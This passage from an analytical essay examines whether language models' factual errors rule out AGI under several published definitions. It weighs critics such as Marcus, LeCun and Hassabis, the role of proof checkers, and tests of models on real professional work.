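Using a fixed store of approved doses changes what the hospital has to prove, and therefore the verdict. Pharmacists can check every entry instead of estimating an error rate from a sample. The hospital can measure how often the model picks the wrong entry by testing it on thousands of questions with known correct entries. The hospital can also display the drug, patient group and date of last review beside every dose, so the nurse has a chance to notice a wrong match.

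## Whether factual errors rule out artificial general intelligence

Whether factual errors rule out AGI depends on what AGI means, and the best-known definitions treat errors quite differently. This question is separate from whether a system is safe for a particular use, so a hospital can decide that a system isn't safe for drug dosing without deciding whether it is generally intelligent.

### What three definitions require

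OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that fabricates could still qualify, since it would have to outperform humans only at "most" work, and people make mistakes too. Autonomy is the harder condition to meet, because a system isn't highly autonomous if an employee has to check everything it writes. Sam Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, restated the company's AGI mission in *Our principles* without defining the term.

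Published results on paid work are still well short of the charter's standard. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI agent's work on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out. Newer models may do better, but 15.8% is far from "most". According to Latent Space, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived. He would need much better results on paid work to support that claim under OpenAI's own definition.

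Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades systems by their performance and the range of tasks they can do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that it considers what a system can accomplish, not the process behind it. A "Competent" AGI must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, and an "Expert" one the 90th, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Fabrication therefore counts only to the extent that it lowers performance. A system that sometimes makes things up can still reach the Competent level on a task if it does at least as well as half of skilled adults. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the framework grades autonomy separately, so a system could be a Competent AGI and still be unsafe to run unsupervised.

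Google DeepMind has since proposed a more detailed test in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists ten mental faculties and would compare AI systems on each one with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. One faculty is metacognition, which includes judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing one's own errors and knowing where a piece of information came from. A model that confidently invents a reference fails at all three. In this framework, a system that performs worse than people in even one faculty doesn't match the generality of human intelligence.

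But people have poor metacognition too. In the spelling experiment from 1960, participants were sometimes wrong even when they felt certain. A model could therefore fabricate occasionally and still do better than the typical person. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, so it isn't clear where current models would rank.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the strictest standard on fabrication. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores systems out of 100, with ten points for each of ten abilities. One ability is retrieving information from long-term memory, with six points for fluency and four for avoiding hallucinations. One sample question is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. GPT-5 scored 57 overall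 and zero out of four on hallucinations. A system that earned every point except those four would score 96, short of the 100 required for AGI.

Even by this definition, GPT-5 lost only four of its 43 missing points to hallucination, and ten because it couldn't store new memories from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every tested skill, not merely someone with a college degree, so many people would also fall short of it.

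How much fabrication lowers a model's AGI score depends on which kind of average the evaluator uses. Adding up points can hide a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system unable to retain anything new would still collect points for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses a geometric mean, which multiplies scores together, so one very low score pulls down the whole result. In memory retrieval, GPT-5 earned 67% of the available points for fluency and none for avoiding hallucinations, which gives a weighted average of 40% but a geometric mean close to zero.

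### Marcus and the missing model of the world

Some critics argue that factual errors reveal something language models will always lack. Some hallucination has been proved inevitable, for example in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025). Such proofs don't establish the critics' claim, because the main one would apply equally to a human brain if a computer could simulate it. The critics' other arguments deserve more attention.

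Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, argues that language models have no stable world model, meaning a lasting internal record of things and their properties that a system updates as they change. He says a system needs such a record to keep its statements consistent with one another and with the facts, and that language models have learned patterns in text instead. Copilot's self-contradictory answer about the pope fits this argument well.

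The premise that these systems don't build world models has become harder to defend. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. While playing them, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact notes on the game's state and what each control did, and it did better than people on 96% of the levels. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the system builds and uses symbolic world models. He considers this a vindication, since he had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade. He thinks the key question now is how robust the ability is.

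That is a reasonable doubt. A game has few objects and shows the player the result of every move, so a wrong belief soon causes trouble. A model with a wrong belief about who runs PayPal may get no such feedback. Marcus expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Marcus's latest criticisms are mostly about timing and money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that even if models are improving, they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions companies are investing. Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports that he said at a conference in Dubai that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, and that AGI won't arrive in 2027. He could be right about all of this even if later systems of the same kind become reliable.

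### LeCun and compounding errors

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gave a mathematical argument in a 2023 talk, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He supposed that each new word has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n words is still correct is then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each word independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing an error, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-word answer has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build AI around learned models of the world.

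The formula holds if every word carries the same risk of error, the risks are independent and the system never recovers from an error. None of these assumptions is realistic. Words such as "the" and "was" carry almost no risk, while names, dates and figures carry a lot. Errors also tend to cluster, as they did on Humanity's First Exam, so an answer with no errors is more likely than the formula implies.

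The assumption about recovery matters most. Suppose a system that has gone wrong has a 1% chance, at each further word, of returning to a correct answer. With e still at 1 in 1,000, the chance of being wrong levels off at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%, as the answer gets longer.

Models recover from some errors and repeat others. Reasoning models write long drafts in which they can reject an earlier step before they answer. But in Fan and colleagues' tests, some incorrect references from a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. LeCun's argument is therefore a fair warning about systems that write without checking their output. He could reply that a system that makes many attempts and discards the bad ones is already a redesign, but then his argument would no longer apply to many of the systems people use.

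### Hassabis and inconsistency

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is more concerned with inconsistency. In 2025 he pointed out that models could reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in school mathematics. He argued that a team of experts should need months to find an obvious flaw in an AGI, whereas one person could find one in the models of the time within minutes.

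Current models still have such flaws. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes answered an easy question correctly once but missed it, or a close variant, on another try. Results on professional work can be far less consistent. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a test in which models tried each accounting task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 21.5% of the tasks at least once, but no model solved more than 2.6% all eight times. Muse Spark must therefore have failed at least once on nearly nine in ten of the tasks it solved. All of the models Mercor named have newer versions.

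General intelligence may not require the absence of easily found flaws, since people have them too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. Such flaws would count against a model if it had many more of them than people do, or had them in tasks that matter more.

Hassabis expects AGI to arrive, possibly after one or two further breakthroughs, and doesn't claim that the inconsistency is permanent. Some of it already seems to be going away, since Fable 5.2 was much more consistent on Humanity's First Exam than the previous version.

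### People, tools and reasoning

Defenders of language models reply that people are generally intelligent even though they misremember events and misquote papers. This refutes the claim that any fabrication disproves intelligence. Some patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, for example, often invent memories but keep much of their ability to reason, and nobody would say they are no longer intelligent. The reply shows only that models' errors don't settle whether they are intelligent.

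Another reply is that a model with a search engine and a fact-checker should get credit for what the whole system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree, calling reliance on search a "capability contortion" that hides the model's inability to retrieve facts reliably from its own memory and its lack of lasting memory of its experiences. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, including built-in tools, because customers use the whole system and its parts may be impossible to separate. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They say that people in the comparison should at least get the same tools.

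The software around a model can change its test results. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 99% with different software connecting it to the games. Testing the whole system makes more sense for the charter's definition, which is about work, since employees are allowed to use reference books. A test of memory should exclude search, which would let the system look up answers instead of recalling them. Critics and defenders can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the system is an AGI.

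Defenders also say that knowing facts is different from reasoning. An encyclopedia contains many facts but can't reason, and a brilliant physicist may know little history. This argument is stronger for ignorance than for fabrication. A physicist who doesn't know when a treaty was signed will usually say so, whereas a model that makes up a date has also failed to detect that it lacks the information. That is a failure of metacognition, which Burnell and colleagues count as part of general intelligence.

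### Why proof checking helps

Mathematics provides the best evidence that a system can reason well and still get facts wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that a computer has checked it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

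In October OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Her assessment is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems can only recombine what they have read.

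Language models have become more capable but still make factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and has helped solve long-open problems. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still made some material hallucinations on Harvey LAB-AA, even though it had access to the client's files.

This is partly because mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program then checks each step and rejects the proof if a model has cited a theorem that doesn't exist, whereas a made-up court case is caught only when someone looks it up.

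A reliable checker lets an unreliable system find a correct answer by trying repeatedly. If each attempt at a proof independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, then 10,000 attempts have a more than 99.99% chance of including at least one correct proof, which the checker will identify. Without a checker, a reader would have about ten correct proofs mixed in with about 9,990 wrong ones.

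The checker has to be very good, because wrong attempts can vastly outnumber right ones. The table assumes that 1% of attempts are right and that the checker accepts all of those:

| Wrong attempts that the checker accepts | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |

Lean comes very close to the first row, but checkers for everyday facts don't. Fan and colleagues' automatic judge, for example, disagreed with human checkers on about 12% of claims. It also needed a source to read, and a source can be wrong or out of date. Someone has to ask a clinic's patients to find out whether they were more satisfied this year, because no set of rules can establish that from first principles.

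Developers can also use a proof checker in training to reward correct proofs without a person grading them. Training a model on facts requires an answer key, which people have to research and which will contain some mistakes. Models should therefore improve faster in mathematics than in most factual subjects, as Marcus's prediction about Astra suggests.

Some other work can be only partly checked by automatic means. Software tests catch many programming errors, and a database can confirm that a reference exists. Even in mathematics, a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement, and a person still has to make sure that statement expresses the original problem.

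### Work without a proof checker

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own employees' work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied Epoch's standards for its staff, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

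Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment, roughly as Marcus had expected.

GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that resembles a hallucination. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then drew a false conclusion from real data, presenting these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

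Epoch published another round of tests in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. The six included the two models that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's overall ranking of AI models. On the research tasks, Hong mostly describes weaknesses other than fabrication. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. A model that never invented facts would probably still fail many of these tasks.

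The result of "none on any task" also makes the models look slightly worse than they are. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. The test also covers only one employer, whose staff are probably more skilled than the median professional. A model could therefore fail all of Epoch's tasks and still reach the "Competent" level of Google DeepMind's framework on similar work.

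Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, reached a similar view of the remaining weaknesses through much less formal testing. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Mollick writes that its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". In one test, he had it rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable used separate agents to compare claims with their sources, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked the result himself and with other AI systems. But the first version was joyless, and it included confident readings of the poems that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Fable didn't identify either problem until Mollick pointed it out.

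### Intelligence, autonomy and trust

People draw three easily confused conclusions from a system's factual errors: that it isn't intelligent, that it can't work alone, and that nobody should trust what it says.

The evidence that factual errors rule out AGI is weak. A standard that excluded every system that fabricates would exclude some people, and systems that invent facts have also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Errors can still show that a system doesn't meet a particular definition of AGI. GPT-5's hallucinations alone would have made it fail Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and a model with much worse self-knowledge than people would fail Burnell and colleagues' proposed test. But such a model could still be a Competent AGI under *Levels of AGI* if it performed well enough on most tasks.

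The case that errors limit autonomy is much stronger. Epoch's staff caught Astra's false finding because they read the work. If another agent had used it to plan the next experiment, the mistake could have wasted weeks. Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business and found its plan plausible. He stopped before it could take customers' money because he worried it wouldn't give them anything good in return.

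An agent can safely have more autonomy when its errors are easier to catch before they do harm. OpenAI's agents could work on a proof for 88 hours because a computer could check the result. An agent that writes to customers or orders medicines may do harm before anyone notices a mistake. Such errors are an obstacle to AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, because the charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous. They become less of an obstacle as models get better at checking their own work or people build better checkers.

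Whether to trust an AI system's answer depends more on the particular claim than on the system's intelligence. A mathematician can accept a computer-checked proof without trusting the model that wrote it, but would have good reason to look up a birthday that the model supplied from memory. So even if Amodei is right that hallucinations don't block the path to AGI, a hospital could still be right to refuse an AGI's unchecked advice about drug doses.
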